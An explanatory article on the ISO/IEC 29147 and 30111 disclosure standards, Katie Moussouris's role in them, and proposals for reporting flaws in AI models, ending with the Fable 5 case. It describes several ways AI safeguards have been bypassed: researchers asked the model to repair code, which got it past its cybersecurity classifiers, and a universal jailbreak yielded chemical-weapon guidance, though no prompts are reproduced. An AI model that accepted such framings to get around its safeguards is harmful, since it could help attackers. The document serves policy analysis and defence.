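# Katie Moussouris and the ISO vulnerability disclosure standards as a model for reporting AI flaws

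## What ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 require, and Moussouris's part in writing them

ISO/IEC 29147 and ISO/IEC 30111 are international standards for dealing with security flaws in software. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a company receives reports of flaws from outsiders and tells its users about the remedy. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and repair in between. Together they describe coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who discovers a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it, and the details are published once a remedy is ready or a deadline has passed. Companies that build AI models now also receive reports of other kinds of flaws, such as a chatbot that a user has talked past its safeguards or a model that behaves badly when nobody is attacking it. Whether the same process can deal with these flaws depends largely on what the two standards require and on their wording,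 which is looser in places than a newcomer might guess.

Katie Moussouris, an American security researcher, coauthored both standards. She began helping to edit 29147 in about 2008 while at Microsoft, where she founded Microsoft Vulnerability Research, the company's first programme for coordinating responses to flaws that affect several vendors. She later created Microsoft's first bug bounty, a programme that pays people for valid reports. In 2016 she helped to set up the Pentagon's first bounty and founded Luta Security, a consultancy that helps organisations run such programmes. She also advised US negotiators on the Wassenaar export controls. The biographical note to her May 2026 post for Luta Security, *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza*, also lists her work on the British government's first disclosure programme and her seat on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that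 examined major security incidents.

Coauthoring an ISO standard gives a person limited control over its content, because national standards bodies vote on each draft and at least 75% of those voting must approve it. The standards therefore record what many countries' delegates could accept. Moussouris gives her own opinions much more bluntly in her posts and interviews.

### Editions, revision and legal standing

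The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the two standards jointly. ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Vulnerability handling processes* (2013), which covers the vendor's internal work, came first, on 22 October of that year. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2014) followed in February. Both are now in their second editions, 29147 since October 2018 and 30111 since October 2019.

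The disclosure standard was free for a while. ISO dropped its charge of 138 Swiss francs for the 2014 edition after a request from Moussouris and Art Manion of the CERT Coordination Center, which passes vulnerability reports between finders and vendors, iTnews reported in *ISO vulnerability disclosure standard now free*. ISO's catalogue lists the current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), at 179 francs.

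ISO/IEC is revising both standards. It confirmed the 2018 edition of 29147 in 2024 but has since marked it for revision, and on 8 October 2025 it registered the project to replace it, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes*. The comment period on a working draft to replace 30111, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, closed on 25 February 2026. The current editions apply to vendors, while the proposed scopes apply to "anyone who practices vulnerability disclosure" and "anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities", which would include coordinators and companies that report flaws in other people's software. Neither proposed scope mentions AI.

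The European Committee for Standardization approved both standards unchanged on 3 May 2020. Its rules required the national standards bodies of 34 countries to adopt ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), the European edition of 29147, as a national standard by that November and to withdraw any conflicting standards. The same applied to 30111. For companies, 29147 remains voluntary, since its scope covers vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure". In the United States, the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write disclosure guidelines for federal systems that follow the two standards as far as practicable. Customers can also write 30111 into their contracts, as its introduction suggests.

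### What counts as a vulnerability, and who does what

ISO/IEC 29147 covers the reports a vendor receives from outside and the acknowledgements and advisories (notices that describe a flaw and its remedy) it issues. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), the European edition of 30111, covers the vendor's internal handling of a flaw, which follows the same course whether an outsider or the vendor's own testers found it. Each standard requires vendors to use the other alongside it.

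Under the current ISO/IEC 29147, a product or service has a vulnerability if the way it works breaks a security policy, whether or not anyone has written that policy down. This doesn't require a coding error, which the introduction lists as one of several causes, along with configuration errors, design oversights and insecure protocols. The 2014 edition defined a vulnerability as a "weakness of software, hardware, or online service that can be exploited". It explained elsewhere that the policy in question was the user's, while the current definition doesn't specify whose policy counts.

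Under that wording, a model that reveals one customer's data to another when someone phrases the request cleverly has a vulnerability, even if nobody can point to a faulty line of code. But the wording covers only security. ISO/IEC 29147 lists the attacker's targets as confidentiality, integrity, availability, operation, "or some other security property". A model that flatters its users or gives poor medical advice may well break its maker's rules, but neither problem fits easily into that list.

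The current text defines the vendor as the individual or organisation "responsible for remediating vulnerabilities", which can be the developer, a maintainer, a supplier, an installer or a service provider. The 2014 text defined the vendor as whoever developed the product or was responsible for maintaining it. The newer definition depends on who has the duty to fix vulnerabilities. This is sensible for software that has changed hands, but it doesn't help when several companies each believe the duty is someone else's.

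The finder is whoever discovers the flaw. The 2018 edition calls this role the "reporter" and sets no special requirements for it, so an amateur qualifies, as does someone who passes on another person's discovery. But a reporter must be an individual or an organisation, so on a literal reading an AI system that finds a bug needs a person or a company to report it. A coordinator helps finders reach the right vendor, brings vendors together when a flaw affects several of them, and may check reports or publish advisories. Users operate the product or rely on the service, and need enough information to judge their own risk, though they may not know which components they are running.

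Another company often sits between the vendor and the user. The 2014 edition called this company an intermediate vendor. ISO/IEC gave the example of a firm that installs its own healthcare software on a computer and operating system bought from others, then sells the complete system to a doctor. The firm cannot fix the operating system, even though the doctor is its customer. A business that builds a product on somebody else's AI model is in much the same position.

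### One bug, from report to repair

Suppose a researcher finds that opening a malformed image makes a photo viewer overrun a region of memory and execute instructions hidden in the file.

Before any of this happens, the vendor should have a public disclosure policy. The only element 29147 requires in that policy is a preferred means of contact. It recommends including guidance on what to put in a report, secure channels and recognition for finders, while legal terms and a disclosure timeline are optional. Under 30111 the vendor must also keep an internal policy for its staff, which should name the people responsible at each stage, guard against leaks before a fix exists and set a target schedule for developing remedies.

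The researcher now sends a description of the flaw, perhaps with a sample image that triggers it. The vendor logs the report under a unique identifier and acknowledges it. The 2014 edition recommends acknowledging reports within seven calendar days.

The vendor then verifies the report. Its product security incident response team, which handles outside reports, passes the case in confidence to the division that makes the viewer. Engineers there try to recreate the researcher's set-up and reproduce the failure. They look for the root cause, judge how serious the flaw is and check whether other products share it. A report can also end at this stage. Argus' *ISO/IEC 30111:2013 Information Technology*, a security company's summary of the first edition, lists the possible reasons: nobody can reproduce the bug, someone has already reported it, the product is obsolete, the bug has nothing to do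 with security, or it belongs to a third party.

A vendor may trace a reported flaw to code that someone else maintains, a case common enough in principle to need its own procedure. If the faulty code in an image viewer belongs to a library that volunteers maintain, the viewer's vendor becomes a finder and reports the flaw to them. Every other program that uses the library may be exposed too, and a coordinator may have to get all their makers to agree on a publication date. A technical report, ISO/IEC (2022), applies both standards to such cases and distinguishes between vendors that coordinate, those that mitigate and those that depend on someone else's fix.

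Once the engineers have a repair, they test whether it stops the malformed image and whether the viewer still opens ordinary ones. The vendor then releases the repair. Under 30111, it should publish an advisory at the same time, so that users who learn of the danger can act on it. The 2014 disclosure standard allowed an earlier advisory if attackers were already exploiting the flaw or people were discussing it in public. The advisory identifies the affected versions, the impact and the remedy, and may credit the researcher. After users install the update, the vendor collects their feedback, because a first repair is sometimes incomplete or breaks something else.

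### What the process assumes

The photo viewer's bug gets fixed because it meets several conditions. Neither standard states them as requirements, but the steps make little sense without them.

The standards handle long supply chains by having the report passed along until it reaches an identifiable party who can change the product. This works as long as such a party exists.

The fault is also reproducible. The image that crashed the viewer on the researcher's machine makes the same version fail on the engineers' machine, and if it doesn't, the vendor has grounds to close the case. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a failed attempt to reproduce a report is much weaker evidence against it.

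There also has to be a remedy, which ISO/IEC 29147 defines broadly as a change that will "remove or mitigate" the vulnerability, so a new setting or a workaround counts as well as a patch. A flaw that the vendor can only make rarer still fits the standard, but one that it cannot even mitigate fits badly, because the timing of publication depends on the remedy. The 2014 edition briefly considered a vendor who is unable to remove the vulnerability at all. It made the intermediate vendor responsible for informing its customers, since they may need to stop using the device or some of its functions. That advice is meagre, and the text acknowledged that it may mean the flaw becomes public with no fix expected.

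Finally, the remedy has to reach the people at risk. The vendor of an online service does this alone by changing its own servers, and the same would hold for an AI model that people use through its maker's website. A remedy for software on users' own machines depends on users to install it, and they are often slow. Luta Security's post cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches in 2025, up from roughly 5% in 2023. Moussouris adds that most of those vulnerabilities already had a patch that the victims had not applied.

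### Moussouris on channels without capacity

A vendor can meet all these conditions and still fix very little. Moussouris has argued for more than a decade that finding bugs was never the hardest part. She says the hard work is triaging them in context, assessing their impact, and designing and testing a remedy. ISO/IEC 30111 covers these processes, which she describes as underdeveloped at most organisations for decades. The surge of AI-found bugs in 2026 has put them under new strain.

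The argument applies to both vulnerability disclosure programmes and bug bounties, the two arrangements Moussouris is known for. A vulnerability disclosure programme lets anyone submit a report, with no promise of money. A bug bounty pays for valid reports, which gives people a reason to look for flaws. Moussouris treated the two separately in a 2022 post on metrics for improving each. A vendor can satisfy 29147 without paying anybody, but under either arrangement it still needs engineers to act on the reports.

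Her warning was sharpest in 2020, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered every US federal agency to open a disclosure channel. A Luta Security post compared this to advertising a great-uncle's prize-winning barbecue without first building him an industrial kitchen, and predicted "half-baked mitigations, very slowly". Moussouris, who has set up a government disclosure programme herself, was objecting to agencies inviting reports before they could handle them, not to the channels themselves. The post gives no figures for how the agencies fared, so it leaves her prediction untested.

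She offers Zoom as the opposite case. Reports to the video-calling company rose almost overnight when the pandemic hit in 2020, and Luta Security says it improved Zoom's handling process and cut the case load by 37% in weeks. This is some evidence that process matters when the number of reports jumps, but weak evidence of how much. The figure comes from a consultancy describing its own client, and it doesn't separate cases Zoom closed by fixing something from duplicates and invalid reports that better sorting would have cleared. It is also unknown how far the case load would have fallen anyway as the first rush passed.

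The standards support her on the principle, but ISO/IEC 30111 only recommends, and does not require, that top management make sure resources for handling vulnerabilities are available. Luta Security sells help with this. Its Vulnerability Coordination Maturity Model measures how well developed an organisation's workflows are, and the company offers a free assessment against it. One symptom it looks at is duplicate reports, which Luta Security sees more often where software is less mature and where organisations are slow to create or apply patches. This is what one would expect if finders keep running into unfixed bugs.

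Moussouris also cites the Cyber Safety Review Board's study of the response to Log4j, a logging library whose 2021 flaw affected a vast amount of other software. According to her summary, the teams that fared best had built their processes beforehand. She sat on that board, so the study is not quite independent of her, but it draws on many organisations' experience of one emergency rather than a single client's.

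## Schemes for reporting flaws in AI models

Even a company with plenty of engineers may not know how to respond to a report of a flaw in an AI model. The flaw may not be a vulnerability as ISO defines it, and the company that receives the report may not be the one that can fix it.

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. It built the chatbot by downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, from a hosting site and adding instructions and a product catalogue. A researcher then notices that when customers mention feeling better, the chatbot often tells them to stop taking their antidepressants at once, which can cause withdrawal symptoms. She tries the same conversation on two chatbots that run on other companies' models and gets the same advice in about one attempt out of three.

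### Whether bad advice is a vulnerability

Nobody has attacked the pharmacy's chatbot or seen data they shouldn't, so its advice falls largely outside the ISO definition of a vulnerability, which covers only security. The CVE programme, which gives public identifiers to software vulnerabilities, similarly requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability.

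Counting every wrong answer as a flaw wouldn't work either, because everyone expects a model to give some. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) illustrates this with a spam filter. A report of one missed email is of little use to the filter's maker, and even thousands of missed emails may need nothing more than the next scheduled retraining. But a report that describes an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. Some outputs would also be unacceptable to a developer even once. A single screenshot of the antidepressant advice therefore proves little, and the researcher needs to show how often the advice appears.

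Reports of bias are even harder to verify. The reporter may have drawn an unrepresentative sample of the model's answers, and the vendor can dismiss a sound report by insisting that the system is within its normal error rate. Outsiders usually can't check either side's claim.

To deal with this, Cattell and his coauthors proposed a process modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They define a flaw as any "unexpected model behavior" outside the intent and scope set by the model's designers. This definition is only usable if the vendor has written down the intent and scope, so they propose adding both to the model card, the document in which developers describe a model and its uses. The intent section would contain a mission statement and, where possible, numbers, such as a malware detector's false alarm rate. The scope section would list the known problems that the vendor can't or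 won't fix within the next year.

A finder would submit sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The vendor would check that the samples support the report and then decide whether they violate the card. It could reject the report as out of scope or because the samples were statistically unrepresentative. The finder could then appeal to an independent panel, which could look at the vendor's confidential data without passing it on. If the panel sided with the finder, the vendor would have to start work on a remedy. Accepted samples would also become regular tests, since a flaw that disappears in one version can return in the next.

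The weak point is that vendors write their own cards. A pharmacy that lists "may give inaccurate medical information" as a known limitation has put the antidepressant advice out of scope before anyone reports it. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the card for a bare model, one meant for others to build on, can exclude most flaws this way. Their partial answer is a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, whether or not the vendor intended that use. The pharmacy then could not exclude medical questions that its customers ask every day. Cattell and colleagues leave open how many users are enough.

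A pilot planned for the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference was to use model cards, statistical evidence and a panel to settle disputes. The winner of its prize for best single submission explained in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* that the aim was to find major flaws in a language model rather than one-off jailbreaks. An exercise like this can test the evidence and the appeals, but it can't show much about a flaw that several companies share.

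### Who should receive the report

Every organisation that contributed to the pharmacy's chatbot can do something about the advice. The pharmacy can add an instruction or filter the answers today. The developer can train a better version, though it can't change copies people have already downloaded. The hosting site can put a warning on the model's page or take the file down. A supplier of training data can remove the texts that led the model to give the advice, but this helps only models trained later. ISO defines a vendor as whoever is responsible for remediation, which fits all four organisations to some degree.

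The researcher could try to trace the fault, as engineers do with ordinary software, by running the downloaded model without the pharmacy's instructions. If the model still gives the advice, the pharmacy probably didn't cause it. But the researcher couldn't tell from this test whether the fault came from the developer's training methods or the data it bought, or why two other companies' models behave the same way. Ruth Appel, then at Stanford, gave a general explanation in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), saying that flaws often carry over between systems with similar training data or architectures.

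A 2025 proposal with Appel and Shayne Longpre of MIT as first authors concentrates on these shared flaws. Its 34 authors came from universities, AI companies and security organisations. Longpre and Appel describe the scheme in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A finder would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, they recommend that the finder also report how often the bad answer appears. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules, and would consider paying for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws.

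The report would go to a disclosure coordination centre, which would send it to everyone who might help fix the flaw, including data suppliers, model hosts and app makers. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay, which the centre would set if the flaw was sensitive. This suits the pharmacy case better than passing the report up a chain, because the researcher doesn't have to work out who is to blame before she reports. But it doesn't settle who must act if each recipient waits for the others.

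### FLARE-AI

Several of the same people have since built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, and released a demo on 1 July 2026. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). The forms had little in common. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the form used by MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and four had no arrangement for sharing reports with other organisations.

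FLARE-AI accepts any flaw that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This criterion is close to the ISO definition of a vulnerability, with safety added, and the antidepressant advice easily meets it. A flaw can qualify without involving an attacker or having harmed anyone yet.

The form has up to 30 fields, depending on the answers, and six are required. It first sorts the report by type and checks for child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI does not accept such material, since possessing it can be a crime, and directs it to the authorities. Later fields classify the flaw, the harm, any attack method and the impact. Developers told the team that they also need the model's version, the product the person used it through and the person's location. A customer of the pharmacy would struggle to supply the version, and might not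 know whose model the chatbot runs on.

The finder gets a machine-readable report and a list of suggested recipients, which can include developers, coordinators and incident databases. The team worked on the design with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the model host Hugging Face, the OECD and the AI Incident Database, among others, but taking part did not commit all of them to receiving reports. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), the demo delivered reports to only a few organisations at its release.

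One route for a report is through the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, whose staff review it and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE identifiers, as Lauren McIlvenny explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. McIlvenny, who advised the project, points out that people who find a problem in one system rarely check whether other vendors have it.

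A form that covers many kinds of flaws can still go to recipients who accept only some of them. In the comparison by Longpre and colleagues, the CERT Coordination Center, Anthropic's and Google's forms, and one of OpenAI's two forms accepted only vulnerabilities, while the AI Incident Database accepted almost everything. It would probably be easier to get a report of the antidepressant advice into a database than to someone who can change a model.

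### What AI vendors accept

The best evidence on what companies do with such reports comes from their own policies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a University of Edinburgh study by Piao, Li and Woods for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, examined 264 AI vendors drawn from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. The researchers looked for each vendor's reporting policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no reporting channel for 96 of the vendors (36%), not even an email address for security reports. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

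The vendors that did mention them treated different problems very differently:

| Type of flaw | Policies that name it | Policies that accept it | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions to a model) | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
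| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

These shares cover only the policies that name each problem, and the numbers are small. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report. The makers of the coding tool Cursor, for example, have patched prompt injection flaws that their policy doesn't mention. Even so, vendors show a fairly clear pattern of accepting flaws that break a familiar security property, whatever the mechanism, and often rejecting flaws in the content of a model's output.

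Their reasons vary. Piao and colleagues quote Google's argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and Meta's exclusion of problems that people cannot consistently reproduce. Seven vendors regarded some reported problems as expected behaviour. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* separate vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a feature and call for protections against large-scale misuse. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks but may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The antidepressant advice meets the harm criterion, but it is much less certain that it has a discrete remedy.

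This leaves a gap between what people report to vendors and what goes wrong in public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that the Edinburgh researchers matched to vendors in their sample, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so the 41% probably overstates how common these problems are compared with unpublicized security failures, though this doesn't affect the 5% figure.

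The study would not cover the pharmacy chain, because the researchers excluded companies that only install a chatbot on their websites. Their preliminary look at smaller firms using off-the-shelf AI suggests that these firms' policies have not begun to address AI flaws. The researchers recommend that companies building applications on someone else's model either accept reports and forward the relevant ones to the model's developer, or tell the public whose model they use. Either step would help someone reporting a problem more than a new definition of "flaw" would.

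### When to warn the developer first

Finders who can't rely on a vendor's disclosure policy need their own. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. The policy defines a "security vulnerability" as a reproducible problem that is widely agreed to be undesirable, could give malicious people meaningful help and has a feasible technical fix. These include the most severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of dangerous request. Transluce will generally tell the developer about security vulnerabilities first and publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness.

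Flattery, manipulation and harm to users' mental health fall under "behavioral flaws". For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to notify the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect anyone.

The distinction works well for the pharmacy, because patients who take antidepressants benefit a lot from learning that a chatbot gives bad advice about them, and criminals gain nothing. It works less well for a dangerous jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix, which fails the third part of Transluce's definition even though publishing it could do great damage. For such cases, Transluce has an exception that lets it withhold details likely to help attackers.

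Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, want firmer rules for reporting jailbreaks. They argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers have few safe places to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements that can keep their findings secret indefinitely. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

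The proposal has two tiers. Developers would first open year-round reporting channels, publish the criteria by which they grade jailbreaks, share data on jailbreaks with each other and narrow their non-disclosure agreements. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. Later, an independent clearinghouse would take in reports, grade them consistently and notify every affected company at once, under a temporary embargo. It would also publish how long each company takes to fix its models.

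Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree with Transluce that severe jailbreaks should be kept secret for a period, but they disagree about who should be in charge of it. Transluce makes the decision itself, although an evaluator has its own interest in publishing. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would be more consistent, but they expect AI companies to fund its bounties and help write its grading criteria, so it would need some protection from those companies. Their scheme also wouldn't help the pharmacy's customers, who get the dangerous advice without any jailbreak.

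### Moussouris and the schemes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an undated remark in which Moussouris asks why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", possibly without any payment. The quotation appears in a passage about software bounties, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave, not Moussouris, extend the criticism to AI labs. Her remark fits their call for narrower agreements, but she does not endorse their clearinghouse in it.

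Moussouris is not known to have commented on Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the 2025 proposal, FLARE-AI or Transluce's policy, or, from 2023 to 2025, on AI red-teaming or bounties for model flaws, though she may have. In July 2025 she discussed how AI was changing the balance between attack and defence on the podcast *Code and Country*. A summary of the episode by the security company Plurilock (2025) also lists exploit markets and the dangers of vulnerability disclosure laws, but doesn't mention flaws in models.

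Moussouris's long-standing argument about capacity also applies to these schemes, though she has not made that connection herself. FLARE-AI could let one person send the same report to a dozen organisations in the time it now takes to fill in one form. If the recipients lack the staff to act on it, they will just have more unread reports. Barton-Cooper experienced something like this in October 2025, when he emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He used the address the company gives for such problems and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies may also ignore reports because a written record could count against them in court, in which case hiring more staff would not be enough.

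## The Fable 5 report: a model behaviour that Moussouris said could not be fixed

In June 2026 a report of another jailbreak got much more attention than Barton-Cooper's email. Within days it had reached the White House, and Anthropic had withdrawn its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Moussouris read the report at Anthropic's request and concluded that nobody could usefully fix the behaviour it described. The ISO process is built around a remedy, so if she is right, it offers little guidance on handling such a report.

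### The release, the ban and the return

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They have different safeguards but share an underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block potentially dangerous cybersecurity requests. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set these classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

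Amazon researchers found that asking Fable 5 for help repairing code could get past its safeguards. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

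On 12 June officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to get the government's approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

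The order used powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick from Rep. Liccardo's office. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress never designed those powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

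Security professionals objected quickly. According to SC Media, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", on 14 June. Over 40 people, including Moussouris, had signed it by that evening. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatories. Moussouris published her own assessment of Amazon's report on 15 June.

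Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where several agencies examined its changes to the safeguards. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

### Why Moussouris thought there was nothing to fix

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris bases her argument on what the researchers asked for. Defenders routinely want a model to fix faulty code, explain what the fix does and write tests that show whether it works. In her view, a model that does this has not had its safeguards bypassed. She told *The Atlantic* that it was "the model working as intended", in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog.

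She then argues that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed, and any attempt would only weaken the model for defense", because removing it would make the model worse at repairs. A model has to recognise a flaw before it can fix it, and a good test of a patch will usually try to trigger the original flaw.

She also argues that other capable models can do the same, including foreign and open-weight models that US export controls cannot reach. Attackers can therefore switch models, while defenders lose one of their best tools. She concludes that the controls harm defence and do nothing to stop attacks.

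Anthropic's tests support her claim about what other models can do. Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also reported that every model it tried, even its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, also said that the findings did not appear unique to its models. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that Fable 5 could not find every security bug in the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack.

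But if attackers can easily switch to another model, so can defenders. Moussouris's argument works well against the export controls, which took away everything Fable 5 could do, including work it did better than its rivals. It is weaker against a filter that blocks only what other models can also do.

### The Wassenaar comparison

Moussouris had dealt with export controls on security work before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among several dozen countries on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software". By her account, the wording was so broad that it accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defence. Someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed an export licence before sending the company the details. She served on the US technical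 expert group that spent years renegotiating the controls and won exemptions for defensive activity.

The comparison fits the order of 12 June well because in both cases the government restricted a technology that attackers and defenders both use, and defenders were more likely to obey. In her July follow-up, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris adds the example of the 1990s export controls on strong encryption, which led companies to ship browsers and web services with weak encryption that attackers could break.

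The Wassenaar exemptions are less useful as a guide to safeguards inside a model. Negotiators could exempt vulnerability disclosure because it is an identifiable activity with a sender and a recipient. A classifier has to rely mostly on the text of a request, which an attacker can word exactly as a maintainer would. Anthropic makes much the same point about penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. Its legitimacy depends on who does the work and under what authorisation, so Anthropic plans to block such requests in Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors. The nearest equivalent of the Wassenaar exemptions would be a way for defenders to prove who they are. Moussouris warns that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos access, which suggests that any such scheme would have to be much broader than Glasswing.

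### The case for the government

The government's best argument relies on Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, so a way around the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5 could hardly be trivial. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar argument in a post covered by *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the ban would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

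An administration official also told Axios that the order singled out Anthropic because no other model surpassed the bar that Mythos had set, so none counted as a national security threat. This answers Moussouris only if the bypass unlocked abilities at the level of Mythos, and Anthropic says it did not. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said the government ran its own tests, but it does not give the results.

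A person familiar with the matter told the news site Semafor that the order came partly because the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If that suspicion was part of the reason, Moussouris and the government were partly arguing about different things.

Kahn (2026) raises another objection in *'Fix this code'*, an article for Fortune. Fable 5 had to find the vulnerabilities to repair them, so an attacker could run the same process on somebody else's code and keep the results. This follows from Moussouris's own claim that finding and fixing need the same ability. To answer it, she has to argue that defenders gain more from that ability than attackers do.

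That is plausible when defenders act on what they find, but Moussouris herself points out that breach victims have often failed to install available patches. A model that writes patches faster won't help such companies much. On the other hand, the new classifier hinders the design and testing of remedies, which she has long considered the harder part of the work.

### How far to rely on Moussouris's account

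In her June post, Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. The researchers had not published it when she discussed it on a podcast on 19 June, according to the episode notes for Security Conversations' *Katie Moussouris on the Anthropic Export-Control Mess* (2026). She acknowledged that others had signed the open letter without reading the report. Their signatures show that many professionals value these models for defence, but do not independently confirm her reading of the report.

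Her description also differs slightly from Anthropic's. She wrote that the researchers took several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts that test patches. Anthropic wrote that in one case the model itself produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Both may be describing the same thing, since a script that checks a patch may work by attempting the attack. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how much of the work the model did.

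Moussouris told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so she was publicly criticising a body she advises. She also runs a company that sells help with handling vulnerabilities and could gain business from models that find more of them. These ties are a reason to want a second reader, though they don't make her account unreliable.

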